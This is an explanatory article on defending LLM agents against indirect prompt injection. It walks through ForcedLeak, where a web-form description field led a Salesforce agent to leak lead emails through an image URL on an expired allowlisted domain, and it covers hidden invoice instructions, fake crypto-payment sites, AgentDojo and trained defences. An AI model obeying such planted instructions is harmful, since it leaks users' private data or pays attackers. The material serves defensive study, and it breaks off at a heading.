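# Securing LLM agents that read untrusted data, from perception to action

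## How an LLM agent senses, plans and acts, and where hostile data enters

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model takes in its instructions and outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox, opens a web page or transfers money. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. Companies sell agents that sort email, write code, book travel and look up customer records. To do these jobs well, an agent needs permissions on real accounts.

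An agent also has to read text written by strangers. Anyone can send an email, and many people can edit a web page or a shared document. When the agent opens one of these, the stranger's text reaches the model alongside the user's request, and if it is phrased as instructions, the model may follow them. The programmer Simon Willison described this attack, called prompt injection, in 2022.

Developers defend against hostile data in two broad ways. In a model-level defence, they train or prompt the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, and rely on its judgement to do so. In a system-level defence, they put software around the model that limits what the agent can do, whatever the model decides. The case for system-level defences starts with how the agent's loop of sensing, planning and acting works.

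### The loop, one step at a time

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice that came by email this week. The agent can search and read the mailbox, look up saved payees and make transfers from the user's bank account. The €480 invoice is genuine, but an attacker who broke into the plumber's mailbox has added a paragraph to the email in text the same colour as the background. In it, the attacker tells any assistant that processes the email to transfer €5,000 to another account first, as a verification step.

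Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop like this:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

$$(E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$$Tr_t = Tr_{t-1} \circ (a_t, obs_t)$$

In the first line, the model *f* picks an action *a* for step *t* based on the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* (every earlier action and what it returned) and a memory *M*, which persists between sessions and includes the developer's standing instructions. In the second line, the action runs, changes the state of the outside world *E* (here the mailbox and the bank balance) and returns an observation. The third line adds the action and the observation to the trajectory, and the loop starts again.

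In the invoice case, the first action is a mailbox search and the first observation is a list of messages. The second action opens the plumber's message, and its text, including the hidden paragraph, becomes the second observation and part of the trajectory. The model therefore chooses its third action from a context (the text it receives at that step) that contains both the user's request and the attacker's. Although the notation separates *p* and *Tr* with a comma, the model receives them as one continuous run of text.

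The paragraph also stays in the context after the agent reads it. In the usual design, as *AgentSys* (2026) describes it, the context accumulates all earlier reasoning, actions and observations, so the attacker's words are still there at the tenth step. If the agent saves a note to memory, they can reappear in later sessions too. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of the risks in agent systems, gives the example of a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that makes the agent open the front door whenever the user later says an unrelated word.

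Roboticists have long divided this kind of loop into sensing, planning and acting, and the division fits LLM agents reasonably well. The agent senses an observation, plans by choosing the next action, and acts by calling a tool. Planning here includes both writing out a list of steps in advance and just picking the next one. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan use a four-part version (observe, orient, decide, act) that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots.

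They find risks at every stage, but their most useful point is how an agent differs from a pilot. A pilot's radar detected physical signals, so an enemy could, with effort, jam it or hide from it, but couldn't simply write on the screen. An agent observes mostly text, which anybody can write, and outsiders control most of the sources worth consulting. This puts the adversary inside the loop "by architecture", as they put it.

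The stages overlap. Fetching a web page is both sensing and acting, because, as OpenAI points out in its guidance on agents and links, the address can contain private data, which whoever runs the site can then read in the server's logs. Sensing and planning also overlap. In Google's map, a perception component must separate the user's commands from untrusted data before either reaches the reasoning core. A simple agent has no separate component for this, and the same model reads the input and plans.

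### The attack and the attacker

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types hostile text into their own turn, usually to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to interact with the agent. They put instructions in external data, meaning anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

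An instruction in an email isn't necessarily an attack. The plumber's invoice probably asks for payment within fourteen days, and the user would want the agent to respect that. Siu and colleagues account for this by defining an indirect injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from a source that has no authority *and* the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. By that definition, the payment to the plumber is fine and the €5,000 transfer is an attack, even though the agent uses the same tool for both and found both requests in the same message.

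Some attacks contain no instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists false data as a separate entry route, with attacker-supplied payment values as one example. The intruder in the plumber's mailbox could leave out the hidden paragraph and change only the account number on the invoice. A model that ignored every injected instruction would still pay the intruder. The survey's other entry routes include the agent's stored memory and the names and descriptions of third-party tools, which the model reads to learn what the tools do. In EchoLeak, a real case the survey describes, a malicious document in a company email led to private data reaching an attacker's server without any user action.

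Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker can do, and people who disagree about defences often disagree about this. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker that this literature now generally assumes, and results on agent security are best read with that attacker in mind. The attacker controls at least one source of external data, knows how the system works, including the defence, and can try again with new wording. The attacker can't change the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the software that enforces the rules.

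The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the defence, which is reasonable because an attacker can often buy the same product and experiment on their own copy. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues flag this as a weak spot, since a stranger's text gains the user's authority when the user pastes it into the request.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

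This confusion also caused SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years web developers built queries by inserting visitors' text directly into commands. A visitor could type a quotation mark to end the text field early, then add a command that the database would run. David C notes that SQL injection has been around for nearly thirty years, peaked around 2010, and is now rare in websites.

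Parameterised queries did the most to end SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with a blank where the visitor's text will go. The database parses the query and settles which parts are commands before the text is filled in. Nothing the visitor types can then become a command, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising malicious input.

The repair works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser classify each symbol in a query as a command or a value. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, natural language has no such grammar, and developers have trained models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, without first separating instructions from data. It applies the same arithmetic to the hidden paragraph and the user's request.

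Model developers wrap each part of the context in tags that give its role: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the user's messages, and *tool* for whatever a tool returned. They then train the model to rank the roles. OpenAI trains its models to rank system first, then developer, user and tool, and wants them to ignore malicious instructions in tool output. Two studies from 2026 used quite different methods to measure whether the tags act as a boundary or only as a strong hint.

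Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each role's tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tags from the internal activity of four open models. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. They then applied it to real user messages wrapped in tool tags, which is roughly the situation of an agent that reads an injected instruction. The classifier gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" no more than 20%. It should have answered "tool" if the tags determined how the model represented the text's role.

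An agent is also more likely to obey injected text the more strongly it misreads that text as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, all using the same command with different wording around it, 2% succeeded in the group with the lowest internal "user" reading and 70% in the group with the highest. This is a correlation, but another of their experiments changed the style directly. When they reworded injected text to keep its argument and remove only the style of the role it imitated, success fell from 61% to 10%.

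*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how models handle conflicting instructions by scoring 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. It varied where the instructions appeared in the context while keeping their wording fixed. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time, compared with 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages. The system message is supposed to outrank what follows, but every model in Alibaba's Qwen family usually followed later instructions over a policy placed first in the system message. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they acted. In one trial, Qwen3-8B received five naming styles for the same data fields from five sources and used the one in the tool result.

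None of those conflicts was an attack, and the models tested were open ones with up to 122 billion parameters. The strongest commercial systems may well keep roles apart better, as gpt-oss did. Still, a boundary between roles that shifts with the order of the lines is too unreliable to protect bank transfers from instructions in a stranger's email.

Nobody has shown that a firm boundary between instructions and data is impossible. An ordinary model encodes a word the same way whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architectural change that rotates the encoding of data so that the two differ from the start, and reports better separation. Schneier and Raghavan say only that prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in today's models, and David C says there is a good chance it will never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection has. But an agent deployed now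 has to be safe with existing models, and David C's description of such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" seems right. In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. The classical kind can be fixed, but for LLMs he recommends designing on the assumption that the trick will sometimes work, and not using an LLM where the remaining risk is intolerable.

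### Hostile data that is still worth reading

The working rule is therefore to treat all external data as hostile, meaning that the agent may use it to inform an answer but not to authorise an action. Authority has to come from the user, the developer, or a policy, which is a set of rules about what the agent may do and where data may go during a task. The agent can learn from the email that the plumber wants €480, but it needs authority from one of these sources to make the payment.

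This principle isn't controversial. The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, already required models to treat instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information (quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). People disagree about how to enforce it. A rule that the model itself has to apply depends on the same weak boundary that the attacker is exploiting.

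An agent that refuses to open the email can't find out what the plumber is owed, so it fails at its job even when there is no attack. Filtering out anything phrased as an order causes a milder version of the same problem, because it would also remove the payment terms. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a certain file, which can be destructive in one context and routine tidying in another, even though the wording is identical.

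The rule covers only actions. If text in a hotel's listing persuades the agent to recommend that hotel, the user gets bad advice even though the agent has taken no forbidden action.

Many ordinary requests require the agent to act on external data, and these are harder to secure. Suppose the user has authorised a payment to the plumber, but the amount and the account number are in an email. If the agent trusts both, a thief who altered the account number gets the money without having given the agent any instructions. But the user might as well make the transfer by hand if the software insists that every detail come from a trusted source. A reasonable policy would let the email supply the amount, up to some limit, and require the account to match a payee the user had saved earlier. If it didn't match, the agent would ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this sort the deepest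 open problem in the area. They doubt that asking is a good general answer, because people tire of approving things and attackers can target the person who approves.

### Rules from older systems

Most system-level defences reuse ideas that computer security worked out in the 1970s. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a 1975 list of design principles. An agent paying one invoice doesn't need permission to delete mail or add new payees. Google recommends also adapting the permissions to each request. Least privilege reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do. But controlling only which tools the agent has can't separate the €480 transfer from the €5,000 one, because both need the transfer tool.

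The system needs a reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. He required that the monitor run every time, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it sits between the model and the tools. When the model outputs a request for the €5,000 transfer, the monitor compares the request with the policy and blocks it before it reaches the bank. A second LLM makes a poor reference monitor because nobody can verify it and the attacker's text can manipulate it too.

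The policy still has to define which requests are legitimate, and for this designers use Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model, which assigns levels of trust to programs and data. In the version that suits agents, a process that reads data from below its own level drops to that level, and no process may write to a level above its own. A process that has read low-trust data therefore may not authorise high-trust actions. David C recommends almost the same rule for LLMs, crediting an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

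This rule is too strict if applied literally to the invoice. The agent starts with the user's authority, but once it opens the email, its authority drops to that of whoever wrote it. The plumber has no right to move money out of the user's account, so the monitor blocks the plumber's payment as well as the thief's transfer. A usable design needs a way to allow the legitimate payment, such as asking the user to confirm it or fixing the list of steps before the agent opens any email.

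### Measuring both kinds of failure: AgentDojo

A defence can fail, then, by letting the attack through or by blocking the user's work, and a test has to record both. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test suite on which many designers of defences now report results. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and invented data. Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, from a total of 27 goals, gives 629 cases: 40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. One banking case closely matches the invoice example: the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker's goal is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account.

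The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, in an email body or a web page. After each run, code checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the agent transferred the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. Under attack, the agent gets credit only if it finishes the task and does nothing for the attacker, so paying both the plumber and the thief counts as a successful attack and no utility. An agent that refuses to open any email scores 0% on both measures, so a low attack success rate alone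 does not show that an agent is both secure and useful.

An attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt works with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5% per attempt, an attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and more than a 99% chance in a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, because a wording that failed once may well fail again and the attacker may learn from a failure. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows why single-attempt figures overstate how well a defence protects against an attacker who keeps trying.

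A low attack success rate may also reflect a weak agent, which can fail at the attacker's goal just as it fails at the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Scores also depend on the implementation. In UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation of the suite for the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 31.4% of cases, compared with 47.7% on the original leaderboard with the same standard attack. The suite has also grown. A US Department of Commerce version added attacks that steal data in bulk, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with their defences.

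In 17% of the cases in the original suite, the tools that the user's task requires are also sufficient for the attack, as with the two transfers. Applying least privilege by removing unneeded tools cannot prevent those attacks.

The suite's main weakness is how people use it. Debenedetti and colleagues meant it as a framework to which others would keep adding attacks, including adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against a particular defence. Much of the published work instead runs it as a static test, with a fixed set of attacks that predate the defence. Narisetty and colleagues criticise this practice, particularly for system-level defences, several of which reportedly stop almost every attack in AgentDojo. Such a score doesn't show whether the defence would stop new attacks written by someone who knows how it works.

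## ForcedLeak: how a web form made a sales agent leak customer records

The bank and travel agency in AgentDojo are invented, but in July 2025 researchers at Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, got the same kind of attack to work on a commercial product. Customers of the software company Salesforce use the product, Agentforce, to build agents for sales and marketing. By filling in a public web form, the researchers got an agent to send the email addresses of sales prospects to a server they controlled. They named the flaw ForcedLeak. It scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale (The Hacker News, 2025).

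ForcedLeak was a demonstration by Noma's researchers, who described no theft by real attackers. They wrote the attacker's text, worded the employee's request and ran the receiving server. They reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July, the day they found it. SecurityWeek's article opens with what an attacker could have done, although its title, *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, suggests that a theft took place.

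### From the form to the server

*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a web forum repost of Noma's full disclosure. The attack starts with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that lets a company put a form on its website or at a conference stand. Anyone who fills in the form is recorded as a lead (a possible buyer) in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where sales staff keep contacts and deals.

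Noma's researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make, and it answered "Orange". They took this as a sign that nobody had confined the agent to sales work. This was weak evidence, since answering a general question is harmless, but it encouraged them to try other requests. They then looked for a field in the web form that could hold their instructions. The name, company and email fields were too short, at 40 or 80 characters each, but the description field allowed 42,000.

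They filled it with four numbered requests. They asked how many leads the company had, repeated the colour question, and asked for the leads' email addresses with every space written as %20, the code for a space in a web address. Last, they asked the agent to end its message with an image, whose web address had a gap for the agent to fill with the email addresses.

The attack had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the lead. In its test, Noma played the employee and asked the agent to check the lead named "Alice Bob", answer their questions and draft them an email with the results. The agent opened the record, read the four requests and carried them out. It searched the CRM for the leads' email addresses and wrote a reply with the image at the end.

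A browser has to request an image from its URL to display it, so the email addresses reached Noma's server as soon as the reply appeared on screen, without anyone clicking on anything.

Salesforce defended against this with a Content Security Policy on its pages, which includes a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. But one domain on the list, with a name beginning "my-salesforce-cms", had expired, so Noma was able to buy it for $5. The browser still allowed images from that domain because it was still on the list.

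### What failed at each stage

At the sensing stage, the system lost the description's provenance, the record that would have shown it came from a stranger. Salesforce's software stored the description in the CRM beside text that the company's own staff had written, and the agent later read it as company data. It made matters worse that weeks could pass between the attacker's visit to the form and the employee's request.

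The planning failure is harder to identify. The employee had told the agent to answer the lead's questions, and those questions contained the attack. A rule that external data may inform the agent but never direct it doesn't quite fit, because a salesperson does want a prospect's questions about things like prices or delivery times to determine what the agent looks up. But the job didn't require anybody else's email address. A policy that limited the agent to Alice Bob's record and the product catalogue would have let it answer ordinary questions without giving it access to other customers' data.

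Noma also chose the employee's wording to trigger the attack, and did not report how often the attack worked or how many other wordings failed. The request is plausible for a sales office. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but it provides little evidence of how reliably the attack worked.

At the acting stage, the outdated list was the control that failed. The agent didn't need a tool for sending data, because it only had to write a reply that the browser would display. A reference monitor that checked only tool calls would therefore have covered the CRM search but missed the leak. The expired domain may not have been the only way to get data out, because the policy Noma printed also allowed images from any address under Amazon's cloud-hosting domain, where Amazon's customers can host their own files.

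Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and took back control of the domain. It began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for Agentforce and the related product Einstein AI on 8 September, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, that its patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that customers' administrators have to add each outside domain their agents need. A newer product, Agentforce Coworker, removes web addresses from its output unless an administrator has approved them, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

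Blocking outside links is a sensible system-level defence, but it covers only one way data can leak. PromptArmor, a security vendor, points out that an agent's tool calls need other protection, such as human approval. Blocking links also wouldn't stop attackers from altering CRM records. Noma warned that they could do this, although it only demonstrated reading them.

### The lethal trifecta

In *ForcedLeak*, Willison called the flaw a "classic lethal trifecta" bug. He had introduced the term "lethal trifecta" three months before the disclosure. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into stealing the data.

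In the Agentforce case, the leads' records were the private data, the description box held the untrusted content and the image was the external channel. The channel is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a developer who has given an agent no tool for sending messages may assume that it can't send any. Willison counts anything that can make a web request as an external channel, including loading an image or showing a link for the user to click.

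This test is useful because developers can apply it by listing what the agent can reach, without knowing how well the model resists attacks. Willison distrusts the alternative, which is to buy a filter that catches, say, 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

He also listed 17 earlier cases of the same kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, as Salesforce later did. The fix is well known, but each vendor seems to apply it only after somebody finds the vulnerability.

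Users who assemble their own agents don't have a vendor to do this for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, makes it easy to combine a tool that reads private files with one that reads strangers' messages. A single tool can also combine these abilities. GitHub's official MCP connector could read both private code and public bug reports, which anybody can file, and it could publish proposed changes that exposed the private code. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

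### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that deletes files or pays the wrong person may leak nothing. On 31 October 2025 Meta published a broader rule, which drew on the trifecta and on a similar rule that Google's Chrome team uses for code. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
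- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record, a file or a bank balance. Meta says that until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't run without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check.

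The agent in ForcedLeak had all three, and removing any one would have limited the sales team in a different way. Without A, the agent could read only leads from people the company already knew, which would defeat the purpose of a public form. Without C, it could research an answer, but an employee would have to approve anything sent outside the company. Removing B seems the least disruptive here, since the agent could have answered most prospects without seeing anyone else's record.

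Approval also has to come before any data can leave. An employee who reviewed the draft email before sending it would have been too late, because the browser would already have requested the image to display the draft. The travel assistant in Meta's example avoids this problem because it may visit only web addresses that a trusted source has returned, and none that it has constructed itself.

Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a session. It might browse the web with no access to internal systems, then gain that access after permanently losing the ability to communicate externally. The attacker's text may still be in the context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Meta's definition of C also covers changing things in those systems, so the agent should lose that ability too, but the example mentions only communication.

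Meta also treats a session with a fresh context window as a new start. For an agent with memory, this works only if developers treat its saved notes as untrustworthy input.

### Objections to the rule

Willison liked the rule "*a lot*" when he reviewed it on 2 November 2025, mainly because it added state changes to his own list. But he soon found a problem with Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the power to change state. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, objected that this pair can do harm even if the agent has no access to private systems or sensitive data. He regretted that an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

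Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers most of the objection, but it relies heavily on B. Developers now have to decide which systems matter enough to count under B, and the rule gives little guidance on borderline cases. Ayzenberg's test also concerns harm to the agent's own user. Meta's example of an agent without B is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites. An attacker who hijacked it could flood other people's forms with junk, or put a ForcedLeak-style message into another company's lead form, and the assistant's own user might lose nothing.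 Meta accepts this limit, since it lists spam among the threats that the rule doesn't address.

A more practical objection is that the most useful agents need all three abilities. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, search old correspondence and send replies. The agent that pays the plumber has to read an invoice and move money. Companies buy sales agents to deal with strangers, using customer records, without much supervision. Evoke Security (2025), another vendor, complains that the rule either limits what an agent can do or moves the burden to the user, "which we know fails".

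OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, for example, launched in October 2025 with a mode in which the agent browses without the user's logins, which removes most of B. For tasks that need logins, OpenAI recommended giving the agent narrow instructions on very trusted sites and using "Watch Mode", which pauses the agent if the user looks away from a sensitive page. Willison praised the logged-out mode but thought it unfair to leave security decisions to users. When he tried GitHub and a banking site, neither seemed to trigger Watch Mode.

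Meta admits that some uses people want will fit the rule badly, such as a background process that a person can't usefully supervise, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. For those cases it is researching agents that oversee other agents, but that would again depend on a model's judgement, which the rule was meant to avoid.

The objection seems right about usefulness, but it doesn't make the combination safer. The rule is best read as a way to identify agents that need something stronger than good training. Under the rule, each ability is either on or off for the whole session, but the sales agent needed finer control, such as permission to read one record and reply to one person. Designs that check each tool call or track where each piece of data came from try to provide this control.

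### Injections in the wild

Researchers regularly find new flaws of this kind. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their methods included an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and poisoned memory. The evidence on how much criminals use such methods is much weaker.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its analysts searched for stock phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini to check whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless, typically articles about prompt injection.

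Many of the real ones were harmless too. Some site owners tried to change AI assistants' tone as a joke. Others asked for a better summary, promoted their own business or tried to keep AI readers away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data, and the one it published was evidently an author's experiment. A few pages tried to make an assistant delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

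The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 telltale phrases, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

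Site owners wrote 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Only 220, fewer than 2%, came from users' comments and posts, the closest equivalent on the open web to a stranger's entry in a form. The most common template in the full collection was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Many of these texts look like attempts to obstruct uninvited bots, so counting them all as attacks would exaggerate the threat.

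Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, in 5,200 trials with 13 models summarising web pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was kept. These are rates per trial for mostly crude injections, and a summariser can't take actions such as transferring money, so they don't measure the risk to an agent with tools.

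Both searches would also miss an attack like ForcedLeak. Common Crawl archives public pages, but Noma's text went from a form into a company's private database. Email is private too, so the archive doesn't include it. Both teams also relied on known phrases, while Noma worded its four requests as ordinary customer questions.

In July 2026 Zscaler described two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose, both of which used search-engine manipulation to put fake sites in front of agents (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly needed to fix an error, by paying into the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents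 to rank it as the genuine site.

Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models. The agent made the payment with four of them. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the fake DeBank site as genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. These were sandbox tests, and the report names no victim. The $3 scam also shows why Meta's rule had to cover more than the trifecta, since the agent loses money without revealing private data.

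Email campaigns followed in the autumn. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Barracuda found phishing messages that targeted both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000 that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders posed as executives of the target company, usually wrote to its financial controller, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also added instructions for email agents in white text one pixel high and in invisible characters.

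That resembles the plumber's invoice, with a larger sum. But the visible part of the message was an ordinary fraud that could have fooled a person without an agent. If a company had paid, investigators would need the agent's logs to tell whether the hidden text had made any difference.

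## Twelve published defences tested again by attackers who knew them

An obvious defence against hidden text in an invoice is to train the model to refuse to act on it. Developers already train models to refuse requests for things like weapon-making instructions by rewarding them for declining. This suits a chatbot because the harm is in the text it would produce, and weapon-making instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them.

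An action is harder to judge. Forwarding a file is routine when the user has asked for it and theft when a stranger's email has, yet the agent makes the same tool call both times. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, write *A* for the authority the user has granted and auth(*a*) for the authority that an action *a* uses. The action stays within bounds if

$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

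and it must also serve the user's intent, not an instruction from an untrusted source. The tool call contains neither *A* nor the source of the instruction, so a model can't learn to spot a bad call by studying bad outputs. Refusal is also too blunt. The user does want the plumber paid, and the safe course is to pay the plumber and nobody else.

Li and Zhao overstate their case when they claim that this information is missing from everything the model reads, so that no training could teach it to act safely. The context includes the user's request and tags that mark the tool results, and a model can work out that a request to pay the plumber doesn't cover a €5,000 transfer to somebody else.

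Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a narrower argument that holds up better. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if that is true. But an agent that can't check the claim reads the same words either way, so it pays with the same probability *q*. It therefore pays a false claim with probability *q* and refuses a genuine one with probability 1 − *q*. Training can change *q*, but only by trading one error for the other. A way to check the claim, such as asking the head of department, would help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof doesn't show how often an agent will meet claims it can't check.

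### How the defences work

Most of the main defences against prompt injection try to help the model identify where an instruction came from, rather than whether content is harmful. The simplest do this by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks external text with delimiters or an unusual encoding, so that the model can distinguish it from the user's words. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the external text, so that the model keeps following it.

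Other defences change the model through training. One is the instruction hierarchy, the name for OpenAI's method of training models to rank message roles.

StruQ comes closer to the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. It reserves special tokens to mark where data begins and ends, and filters them out of external text so attackers can't forge them. It then fine-tunes the model on examples with instructions planted in the data, where the correct answer ignores them. However, the model only learns this separation from training, whereas a database enforces it.

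SecAlign keeps the markers and changes the training. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Call this input *x*. The desirable answer *y_w* is the recipe, and the undesirable answer *y_l* is about yoga. For any answer *y*, let *g*(*y*) measure how much more likely the answer has become during training:

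$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it. Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)$$

where β is a scaling constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely, compared with where the model started.

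A model can satisfy this objective without learning anything about sources. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and that models learned to ignore whatever came last. In an agent, that could be the user's own request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 6.2% of AgentDojo's user tasks, compared with 59.8% before training. Its attack success rate was 0%, but that is little evidence of security when the model completed so few tasks.

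In the training examples for Meta-SecAlign, an improved version of SecAlign, about half the planted instructions come at the start of the data, and the model itself writes the example answers. Utility rose to 84.5%, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo's static test.

Detectors are separate programs that look for injections without changing the agent's model. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google sells a proprietary detector, Model Armor.

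Two cleverer designs rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from text in those results rather than from the user's request.

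### Four kinds of attacker

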